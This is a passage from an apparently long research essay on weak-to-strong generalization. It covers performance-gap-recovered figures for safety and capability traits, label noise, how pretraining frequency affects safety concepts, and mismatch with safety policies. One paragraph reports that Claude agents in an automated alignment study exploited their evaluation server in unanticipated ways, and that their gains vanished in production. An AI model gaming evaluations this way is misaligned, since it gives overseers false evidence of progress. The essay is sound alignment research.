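Those near-perfect scores are suspicious because the supervisor had only half a billion parameters. It did equally well on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a newer model of similar size, finetuned on correct answers, averaged 61.9% on five question-answering benchmarks that included OpenBookQA. The format of EleutherAI's examples may have revealed the answers.

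### Unsafe prompts, toxic text and harmless answers

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, measured safety traits directly. They had GPT-2 small supervise GPT-2 medium on telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so

PGR = (0.750 − 0.725) / (0.863 − 0.725) = 0.18.

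The unsafe prompts came from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and S-Eval. These contained too few safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write more. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising ChatGPT's style, so it is unclear how much of the 0.18 has to do with harm.

Their second experiment measured the toxicity of text that GPT-1 and GPT-2 models wrote. They trained on prompts and continuations with low toxicity, then had Perspective API, an automated scoring service, rate the models' own continuations. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Lower is better here, but the PGR formula still works because the numerator and denominator are both negative:

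(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63.

Ye and colleagues' table lists 0.373 instead. This is the share of the gap that the student did not close (0.022 / 0.059). Rounding can't explain the difference, because the three published scores are consistent only with a PGR between about 0.60 and 0.66. The table most likely gives the unrecovered share by mistake, though the scores themselves could contain an error. By the paper's formula, weak supervision recovered more of the gap on toxicity than it typically did on Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

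*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested more recent models, using preference labels from Qwen2.5 0.5B to train Qwen2.5 7B to write harmless answers. GPT-4o judged the answers, and each model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won. The weak model scored 59.82%, the student 61.49% and the ceiling 66.98%, for a PGR of 0.23. With the same two models, the PGR was 0.41 when the goal was more human-like writing.

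In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a similar test on chat preferences, with Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3 4B Base as the student. Two human researchers spent a week refining four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97.

The higher figure may partly reflect how hard the agents searched. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to an evaluation server throughout and that the gains later vanished in production. Anthropic also reports that agents exploited the evaluation in ways it had not anticipated.

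In the table, the rows for the GPT-4 family come from Burns and colleagues, those for GPT-1 and GPT-2 from Ye and colleagues, the one for Qwen3 from Anthropic, and the rest from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Anthropic's figure is for the methods its human researchers refined, and all the others are for plain training on weak labels.

| Trait | Supervisor and student | Score | PGR |
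|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | GPT-4 family | Accuracy | Often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-4 family | Accuracy | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors |
| Sentiment of reviews | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 0.31 |
| Sentiment of reviews | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 0.53 |
| Sentiment, unfamiliar reviewers | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 0.11 |
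| Medical exam questions | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Meditron 70B | Accuracy | 0.18 |
| ChatGPT preferences | GPT-4 family | Accuracy | About 0.1 |
| Chat preferences | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen3 4B | Predicted preferences | 0.23 |
| Human-like answers | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o win rate | 0.41 |
| Harmless answers | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o win rate | 0.23 |
| Unsafe prompts | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | Classification score | 0.18 |
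| Toxicity of generated text | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | Average toxicity | 0.63 |

Most of the safety and preference results are low, but so are several of the capability results. Ye and colleagues' two safety traits differ by 0.45 in the share of the performance gap recovered, which is more than the typical difference between language tasks and preferences in Burns and colleagues' study.

The closest match is between harmless answers (0.23) and review sentiment (0.53), since both use Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B. But the sentiment student is a linear classifier on a frozen model, while the harmlessness student has to write answers. A student can recognise harm and still write a harmful answer, so the harmlessness figure may be lower because writing answers is harder than classifying reviews.

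### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a broader set of traits, with a 14-million-parameter Pythia model as the supervisor and a 410-million-parameter one as the student. They checked whether the student beat the supervisor and the ceiling beat the student, but did not report PGR.

With ordinary weak labels, they found this ordering for two kinds of robustness: accuracy at judging sentiment in text rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and accuracy on inputs altered to mislead the model. They did not find it for fairness, measured as the difference between how often a model predicted a high income for men and for women, or for privacy, measured as how much of a set of Enron emails an attacker could extract from the model.

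The results fit a distinction between robustness and fairness. Robustness is task accuracy on difficult inputs, so a student that has learned the task better will usually be more robust too. Fairness in this sense is a property of the whole set of predictions, and no single income label indicates it. A student that predicted income perfectly would make predictions just as unequal as the true incomes.

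Pawelczyk and colleagues then trained the supervisor with a penalty for unfairness, or the equivalent for the other traits. The fairness penalty made both the supervisor's labels and the student fairer, but the student was no fairer than its supervisor. Adversarial training raised the supervisor's accuracy on misleading inputs from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer surpassed it. The student was still more accurate than its supervisor on unusual styles, by 75% to 72%.

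Fairness and both kinds of robustness improved from supervisor to student only when the penalties were also applied to the student. The student was then learning the trait from the penalty as well as from the weak labels, so the improvement isn't good evidence that weak labels elicit fairness. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the improvement on misleading inputs disappeared.

PGR can mislead when applied to the wrong trait, such as privacy. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, and the ceiling was no more private than the supervisor. When both the supervisor and the student had privacy training, attackers extracted 14% of the targeted text from the supervisor and 26% from the student. If they had extracted 30% from the ceiling, PGR would have been (26 − 14) / (30 − 14) = 0.75, which would look like a success even though the student leaked almost twice as much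 as the supervisor.

### Noisy test labels

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so preference test sets contain more doubtful labels than sets of science questions. Random errors in these labels don't lower PGR on preferences.

Suppose a test has two possible answers and each test label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. A model whose true accuracy is a agrees with the test labels at a rate of

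(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

The leading e cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. The factor 1 − 2e multiplies both the student's gain and the whole gap, so it cancels when we divide. With 20% noise, true accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 are measured as 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74. PGR is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 without the noise and 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5 with it.

Noise makes PGR less precise because it shrinks the gap but not the sampling error. Yao and colleagues tested their harmlessness models on 4,000 comparisons. If the sampling errors in the three scores were independent, a test of that size with the accuracies above would give PGR a standard error of about 0.04 with clean labels and 0.08 with 20% noise. Testing all the models on the same examples usually reduces the standard error.

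Researchers can estimate random noise from how often raters agree. If each rater departs from the underlying preference 20% of the time, two raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. Even a perfect model would then match only 80% of the labels.

Real disagreement is unlikely to be this uniform, since raters presumably disagree more about answers of similar quality. Agreement between annotators therefore carries useful information about individual labels. *ResponseRank* describes a training method that uses this agreement as a sign of how strong a preference is. The method improved accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3 percentage points over the standard method, whose final score it matched with about 30% fewer comparisons.

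Noise that varies between examples can move PGR in either direction. Suppose the student is 10 points more accurate than its supervisor, and the ceiling is 10 points more accurate than the student. If labels for close calls are wrong 40% of the time, a 10-point improvement on close calls raises the measured score by only 2 points. If the student's whole advantage over its supervisor is on close calls and the ceiling's further advantage is on clear cases, PGR falls from 0.5 to 2 / 12, or 0.17. If those are swapped, PGR rises to 10 / 12, or 0.83.

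### When the test repeats the raters' mistakes

Systematic errors are a more serious problem for preference data, because the same kinds of rater usually label both the training and test sets. For example, if raters consistently favour longer answers, a supervisor trained on their labels will learn the same preference and score higher on the test for it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, follows the usual practice of calling human preference labels "gold".

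In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions, raters mislabeled 10. The supervisor has learned their mistake, so it gets all 10 of those questions wrong, and it also gets 20 others wrong. The student answers 5 of the 10 correctly and gets 15 of the other 90 wrong. The ceiling learned from the raters' labels, so it makes only their 10 mistakes.

| | Truly correct | Matches the test labels |
|---|---|---|
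| Supervisor | 70 | 80 |
| Student | 80 | 80 |
| Ceiling | 90 | 100 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0 |

The student has closed half of the real gap, but its measured PGR is zero. It loses a point each time it corrects one of the raters' mistakes, while the supervisor gains a point for repeating the mistake. The same would happen on a harmfulness test if raters mistook alarming words for harm. A student would then lose points for recognising that a question about "strangle options" is about finance.

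This could explain some of the low PGR on ChatGPT's preferences. Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on half of the human comparisons and used them to label the other half, so the supervisors could have learned the raters' habits. But the paper doesn't estimate how often the raters were wrong, or in what way, so we can't calculate the size of the effect from the published results. The problem should be smaller for science questions, because their answer keys depend less on raters' tastes.

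### Ceilings that are too low and gaps that are too small

The strong ceiling is the strong model's score after a particular amount of training on a particular set of labels. Yao and colleagues trained their ceilings on 4,000 examples, and more examples might well have raised them. A ceiling that is too low makes the gap look smaller and PGR larger.

A student can outperform its ceiling, which puts its PGR above 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's activations, whether each of its labels was correct. They trained the network on exam questions with known answers, then used it on other datasets to keep only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. On general knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did significantly better than students trained on the same number of correct labels in one of eight comparisons, and about as well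 in five others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that the filtered examples are easier to learn from. A PGR near 1 therefore doesn't show that a student has reached its limit.

When the supervisor and ceiling scores are close, small changes in any score cause large changes in PGR. In the review-sentiment experiment with Llama models, the supervisor scored 69.74% and the ceiling 71.33%, a gap of 1.59 points, so each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.63. One method for combining several supervisors lowered the student's accuracy to 66.29%, which gave a PGR of −2.18. Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B were only 1.71 points apart on the same task, so the PGR of 0.53 in the table represents a gain of less than one point.

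The harmlessness result has a larger gap, 7.16 points, but a smaller test set of 1,000 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate of about 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the student beat the weak model by only 1.67 points. If the errors in the three scores were independent, the PGR of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.28. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison more precise than this, and averaging over repeated runs would too. Even so, the result is compatible with almost no recovery or with the typical PGR for language tasks.

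A better supervisor can also lower PGR while the student improves. Ye and colleagues trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their labels by voting. The student's score on unsafe prompts rose from 0.750 to 0.754, but the supervisors' score rose more, from 0.725 to 0.731, so PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174. The voting method is still the better choice for a developer who wants the safest model.

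### What could the student do without any labels?

PGR measures gains from the supervisor's score and doesn't account for how well the student would have done with no training. For a large pretrained model, that untrained performance can matter more than the labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results on general knowledge show how large this effect can be. Their supervisor, OLMo 2 1B, scored 43.1%. Their student, OLMo 2 13B, scored 73.8% before any finetuning, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. PGR is

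(74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83.

Yet the weak labels raised the student's score by only 0.9 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score instead:

(74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 0.12.

Their supervisor was not finetuned, unlike those in Burns and colleagues' study, but this makes little difference to the PGR. OLMo 2 1B scored 49.6% after training on correct labels, and using that as the weak score gives a PGR of 0.79.

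A high PGR on language tasks may therefore partly measure what the student could already do. Burns and colleagues' largest models did far better than their smaller ones even when prompted without examples. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without finetuning.

For language tasks, the researchers initialised the output layer with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which a pretrained model may already associate with false and true. For preference models, they used the weights of an arbitrary token, so the scores initially had no particular connection to answer quality. Weak labels could therefore have taught the student just as much in both cases and still produced a much lower PGR on preferences. To check this, researchers would need to prompt the untrained student to say which answer is better and report its accuracy alongside the other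 three scores.

### One set of models, three values of PGR

PGR also depends on how researchers score the models. Suppose the scores for true and false statements again follow bell curves of equal width, with a margin of 1 standard deviation for the supervisor, 2 for the student and 3 for the ceiling. The table assumes the best threshold for each model and equal numbers of true and false statements.

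| Score | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Accuracy and AUROC level off as the margin widens, which shrinks the part of the gap that the student hasn't closed. EleutherAI reports AUROC and Burns and colleagues report accuracy, so their PGRs are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset.

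The choice of metric also determines which mistakes count. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks examples. If a student trained on weak labels ranks prompts well by harmfulness but classifies too few of them as harmful, its AUROC will be high but its accuracy will suffer. This mistake matters in a safety filter because it lets harmful prompts through.

Researchers also have to choose how to score generated text. Ye and colleagues averaged the toxicity of continuations, although they also define a continuation as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. A student that made mildly rude text politer would lower the average toxicity without producing fewer toxic continuations. Win rates depend on the judge and on the answers the model is compared with. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a model's size has little effect on how toxic its text is. The larger model may therefore have had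 no better grasp of toxicity for the weak labels to elicit, and the PGR of 0.63 may reflect other differences between the models.

### How much of the deficit survives?

The deficit on ChatGPT's preferences is probably real. It appears across many pairs of supervisors and students from the same family of models, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, and uniform random noise in the test labels would not lower PGR. Differences in training explain a little of it. On language tasks, but not on preferences, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. The raters' shared biases and the student's head start on language tasks could explain much more, but the published results don't show how much.

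The size of the deficit also depends on the method. Generative finetuning and stopping training at the right time raised PGR on preferences, and an adaptive combination of three supervisors raised it for harmless answers from 0.23 to 0.53. These changes are as large as many of the differences between traits, so a low PGR from plain finetuning doesn't show that a trait is hard to elicit with other methods.

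The evidence on harm itself is too weak to establish that it recovers less of the performance gap than task accuracy. The result on unsafe prompts comes from two small early models, and Burns and colleagues found that smaller students also recover less on ordinary language tasks. The result on harmless answers is too imprecise to settle the question, and the result on toxicity is in the opposite direction.

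Truth may not recover less of the performance gap than task accuracy, because some of the language tasks with high PGRs already test it. Burns and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into question-answer pairs, and the model had to judge whether each answer was correct. In the science datasets, that means judging whether the answer is true. None of these experiments measures honesty, which would require knowing what the student believes as well as which answer is correct.

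## Does pretraining text make safety concepts less salient than capability concepts?

If weak labels elicit safety traits less well than other abilities, the cause may be the student's pretraining text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, so a concept is useful only where it makes that token easier to predict. According to the frequency hypothesis, models encode a concept more strongly the more often it helps with prediction. Safety concepts would then be less salient because ordinary text seldom makes them explicit.

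Suppose a concept helps at a fraction f of tokens. At each of them it saves b bits of prediction loss, beyond what the model's other features already save. The gain from encoding the concept is then

gain = f × b

bits per token. If the difference between singular and plural helps at 1 token in 20 and saves 0.2 bits each time, the gain is 0.01. If some kind of harm helps at 1 token in 10,000 and saves a whole bit, the gain is 0.0001, which is 100 times smaller. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model with limited room in its activations might give harm a weak feature.

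### What the hypothesis predicts

Knowing facts should help a model predict text a lot, because a model that has learned the capital of France can predict "Paris". A separate feature for whether a statement is true should help less. Most text is mostly accurate, so the feature helps only when one falsehood makes another more likely.

Toxicity should be easy to learn, since insults use distinctive words and tend to cluster together. However, a feature that only tracks vocabulary would provide most of the resulting improvement in text prediction. Subtle harm should be only weakly represented. A friend and a burglar can use the same words to ask when a neighbour leaves for work, and the text that follows seldom reveals who was asking.

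Honesty is the extreme case. Models should learn a concept of human lying, because knowing whether a speaker believes what she says helps to predict novels and court reports. But pretraining gives a model little reason to compare its own statements with its own beliefs, because what people wrote doesn't depend on what the model believes. The concept of refusal should be weak after pretraining, because people rarely decline requests the way a chat assistant does, and strong after chat training. The late refusal direction in OLMo 3 fits this, though it would also fit nearly any account of chat training.

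The hypothesis doesn't treat safety as special. A capability that text rarely marks should be just as hard to elicit.

### How a truth direction can form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent truth, using models small enough to analyze in detail. Each training example contains two pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as a country with its capital and a politician with his nationality. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. The model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second is correct, but it can't use style, because correct and random examples are written the same way.

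They also calculated how much a truth feature helps prediction in this setting. If there are very many attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so the second attribute reveals whether the example is true. A model that hasn't inferred this from the first pair loses H(ρ) bits on average, where H is the same uncertainty function as for noisy labels. The loss is 1 bit if half the examples are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and 0.01 bits if 99.9% are.

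With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but at that point it still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. Raising ρ made the truth direction form later, but it still formed at 0.999 and failed to form only when every example was true.

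The model computes truth by comparing what it learned in training with the text it is given. Its attention averages the vectors for the subject and the attribute, which nearly cancel if the two belong together. A false pair leaves a longer vector. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. Normalisation also sharpens the model's next prediction after a true pair.

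A smaller gain delayed the truth direction, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. But a gain of about 0.01 bits was enough to produce the direction eventually, so rarity mostly affected when the concept appeared. In real models, many more concepts compete for the same activations, so rarity may be a greater disadvantage.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same two phases in checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. The model completed 24% of facts correctly at step 3,000, 55% at step 10,000 and 88% at the end of training. A probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.59, 0.67 and 0.83 at the same checkpoints. They think this resembles the two phases, but the two measures mostly rise together. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia.

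Llama 3 8B is more likely to predict a falsehood after false sentences than after true ones. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Steering along the difference-in-means direction for truth tended to raise that probability again.

How strongly training on real text favors such a feature is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.09% of the events were false, and two events from one article were both false 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. One event's label therefore carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, hundreds of times less than in the experiment with ρ at 0.99. A whole article carries more information, as does its style. But the labels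 record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a true report that a meeting never took place counts as false. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, but false statements may not cluster in the same way.

"Truth" in the one-layer model also means only whichever attribute the training data most often pair with a subject. If most of the text repeated a popular misconception, the same mechanism would classify the misconception as true. This explanation of truth directions therefore predicts a direction for what is commonly asserted, which is of little use for honesty.

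### Reliable sources as a shortcut

A model could also learn about truth by learning about writers. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that models group these sources into a truthful "persona". The model can then apply this persona to new topics.

They tested the idea on Alpaca with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe that read only the question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, slightly better than chance. (F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds.) Finetuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge,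 and from 32% to 58% according to people. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain. Finetuning on about 160 truthful examples worked as well as finetuning on four times as many.

This looks like a few labels eliciting a concept the model already had, but the evidence for a general persona is weak. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned only to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, people judged 54% of answers truthful before finetuning and 59% after, with margins of error of about 11 points.

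Their arithmetic experiments are more controlled. They trained small models on equations from several fictional sources, some of which used the wrong meaning of an operator, such as subtraction in place of addition. In one version, certain sources were reliable about nearly everything, and the model gave correct answers on behalf of a reliable source even for an operator it had never seen that source use. In the other version, each source was right about different operators, and the model answered incorrectly for the most reliable of the new sources. Both versions contained true answers for every operator, but only in the first did the same sources tend to be right throughout, a difference that a count of true statements would miss.

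Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever source the model was imitating. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finetuning might only have to change which answer the model selects.

On the persona account, a model will mix truth with formality if reliable sources share a formal style, and a weak supervisor that tends to label formal writing as true will reinforce the mixture. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a truth direction can form without any such stylistic cue, but they don't show that it forms this way in real models.

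### Counting co-occurrences

The most direct evidence linking frequency to linear structure concerns facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's representation so that the model would give a different subject's answer, and they call the success rate of these edits causality.

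Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the pretraining text. It was reliably above 90% once the average pair had appeared about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B's. These thresholds held at both early and late checkpoints.

The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. The average pair appeared together only about 21 times, and causality in OLMo 7B was 44%, yet the model answered 84% of the questions correctly after a few worked examples. A model can therefore perform well on a relation that is rare in its pretraining text and lacks a good linear map.

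Applying this result to safety concepts is an extrapolation. A map from countries to cities differs from a direction that separates harmful from harmless, and names are much easier to count than instances of harm. The study is also correlational, so frequent relations may be linear partly because they are simpler.

If the thresholds did carry over, PGR might not rise steadily with frequency. Weak labels would have the most to elicit for a concept with 2,000 mentions, which would be represented linearly in a 7B student but not in a 1B supervisor. A concept with 200 mentions would be linear in neither model, and one with 20,000 would be linear in both.

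### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data directly. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models for each mixture.

One hypothesis is that rare concepts overlap more with other concepts. In a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with other features, and the overlap fell as their share of the data grew. Steering along a concept's direction also disturbs the concepts it overlaps with.

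In the full-sized models, the average accuracy of toxicity probes apparently rose by only about one percentage point as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, though more of the attention heads reached high accuracy. The effect on behaviour was much larger. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the team had earlier used the same steering method to make LLaMA more truthful.

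| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Finetuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model pretrained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. The preferences row is the closest to weak supervision. There, the same training data lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the 4chan model. This supports the idea that labels change a model's behaviour more when the concept was more common in its pretraining text. It also suggests that probe accuracy is a poor measure of how easily labels can elicit a concept, since a small improvement in the probes accompanied a large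 one in behaviour.

The preference labels came from GPT-4, so they were not weak, and Li and colleagues don't report PGR. Because they kept the amount of clean text fixed, the models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. A control with the same amount of harmless forum chat would show whether the toxicity itself mattered. Toxicity after steering began to rise again above 10% 4chan text.

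### Moral words and moral context

The strong response to toxicity may be due to its vocabulary, in which case the result might not extend to subtler harms. Moral concepts are a useful test because they include both loaded words and cases that depend on context.

Models learn something about morality from pretraining alone. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven base models for five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and fairness, and found a linear direction for each kind in every model. The threshold was low, since an AUROC just above 0.55 could count as evidence of a direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in OLMo 2 1B, the directions for six kinds of moral concern have an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions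 are therefore distinct but share a common component. This arrangement formed before probe accuracy levelled off.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion study of the same model, is more informative about timing. It probed 37 early checkpoints with pairs of nearly identical sentences. Some pairs differ by one morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted"). In others, each word is mild and the moral difference comes from the whole sentence, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or "humiliate" her brother. Two other sets test sentiment and grammar. The table shows the training step at which probes began to succeed.

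| | A single word is enough | Words must be combined |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Other content | 2,000 (sentiment) | 6,000 (grammar) |

If text marked safety concepts too rarely, the moral rows should lag behind the others. Instead, moral content came slightly earlier in both columns, and the large difference is between the columns. Grammar is relevant to every sentence, so it would have come first if the order depended simply on how often a concept helps.

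The grammar probe may have been at a disadvantage because Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence, which could blur word order. The sentences in each "protect" and "humiliate" pair also differ by only one word, so the moral probes could simply have learned those words. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shares almost no contrasting words with the others, and the moral distinction transferred. The results come from a single-author preprint that used one small model and a few hundred pairs. Still, step 5,000 is about 11 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the model's full training, so moral context appeared fairly early.

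How text expresses a concept can also matter more than how often the concept appears. Reblitz-Richardson finetuned the model on flat moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", on moral stories, or on ordinary text. Probe accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases (0.74 to 0.75). But the flat statements, which express morality more explicitly, made the representation less robust. Probes for that model failed at an average random noise level of 5.63, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 for the other two.

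Salience therefore seems to depend on whether a property is visible in the wording or depends on context, and safety concepts include both kinds. Toxicity is often visible in the wording, which fits its salience in the Civil Comments experiment, but whether a question about someone's daily routine is harmful depends on context. Ye and colleagues' student models also recovered more of the performance gap on toxicity than on unsafe prompts, though that evidence is weak. Truth is a partial exception, because large models encode it well once they know the relevant facts, even though a sentence's wording doesn't reveal whether it is true.

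A concept that shows in the wording, such as alarming language, can also compete strongly with one that doesn't, such as subtle harm. How often the competing concept appears in pretraining text then matters as much as how often the intended one does.

### An experiment that varies frequency

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to vary how often a concept appears in pretraining and measure both probe quality and PGR. Burns and colleagues took a small step in this direction by finetuning models on the text of conversations before training them on weak preference labels, but they tried only one amount of this text.

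A fuller experiment would use two safety concepts and two capability concepts, with one in each pair recognizable from wording and the other dependent on context. The safety concepts might be toxicity and subtle harm, and the capability concepts might be sentiment and whether code does what its comment describes. Researchers would train students on corpora in which 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text comes from documents that mark the concept. The rest would come from documents on the same topics and in the same style that don't mark it, so that every student trains on the same amount of text.

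Each student would then learn from the same weak labels. If the supervisor's training data also varied, its accuracy would change along with the student's, and PGR would mix the two effects. The researchers would record probe accuracy, the number of labels a probe needs, the student's score before finetuning, and the ceiling. They should also probe for the most obvious competing concept, such as alarming vocabulary.

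If the frequency hypothesis is right, PGR should rise with frequency for all four concepts, and the difference between safety and capability should disappear when their frequencies match. If context is the obstacle, subtle harm and the code task should have lower PGR than the other two even at equal frequency. If the probes improve as frequency rises but PGR stays flat, pretraining text would affect how well researchers can read a concept but not how well weak labels elicit it. Rival concepts or the supervisor's errors would then be better explanations.

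The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Testing four concepts at four frequencies, with two students for each combination, would take 32 such runs, or at most about 6,100 chip-hours. Finetuning the models from the 4chan experiment on toxicity labels from a smaller model would take even less compute and could be done first. Students with a billion parameters may behave differently from much larger ones, so a positive result would need to be repeated at a second size.

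## Does the model's own idea of harm match a written safety policy?

Even if a model learns a clear concept of harm in pretraining, that concept may differ from the harmlessness policy its developer wants it to follow. The model's concept comes from how people in general write about harm. A harmlessness policy is a written rule for which requests or outputs a particular system must decline or allow. Policy writers also consider the system's users, the law and the company's reputation, so they may forbid requests that few people would call harmful.

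A mismatch could also explain low PGR on safety traits. If the labels follow a policy but the student learns harm in the ordinary sense, the student will be wrong wherever the two differ.

### Three services and one concept

Suppose the same model powers a homework helper for children, a reference tool for hospital staff, and a general assistant, each run by a different company. Users ask all three for the usual dose of a painkiller, a message urging neighbours to vote for a candidate, and a battle scene in which a soldier dies.

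Most people wouldn't call any of these requests harmful. The children's service declines all three. The clinical tool answers dose questions but declines the other two as outside its purpose. The general assistant writes the message and the scene but refers people with dose questions to a pharmacist, because it can't check who is asking.

| Request | Share of requests | Ordinary judgement | Children's service | Clinical tool | General assistant |
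|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose | 10% | Allow | Decline | Allow | Decline |
| Political message | 10% | Allow | Decline | Decline | Allow |
| Violent scene | 10% | Allow | Decline | Decline | Allow |
| Plainly harmful | 20% | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Plainly harmless | 50% | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Accuracy of a perfect harm probe | | | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The last row is the share of requests on which the policy matches ordinary judgement. No system that relies only on the probe's yes-or-no output can be more accurate than this. Each service allows most of the requests that the probe classifies as harmless, so declining them all would lower accuracy.

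A graded harm score with a different threshold for each service would work for the children's service, which could decline everything above a low score. But it can't work for both the clinical tool and the general assistant, because violent scenes would have to score higher than dose questions for the first and lower for the second. At least one of the two can't do better than 90%.

A probe trained on one company's labels could exceed its ceiling by learning to recognise medicine or politics, but it would then be a probe for that company's policy. If all three services get equal traffic, no classifier given only the request can average more than 90% across them. A classifier can reach 90% by declining all three disputed kinds of request, which is correct for two thirds of those requests.

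The ceiling also limits PGR. Suppose the weak supervisor matches the children's policy on 65% of requests, and a strong model trained on correct policy labels matches it on 95%. A student that has learned ordinary harm perfectly matches it on 70%, so its PGR is (70 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.17.

### Experts, crowds and over-refusal

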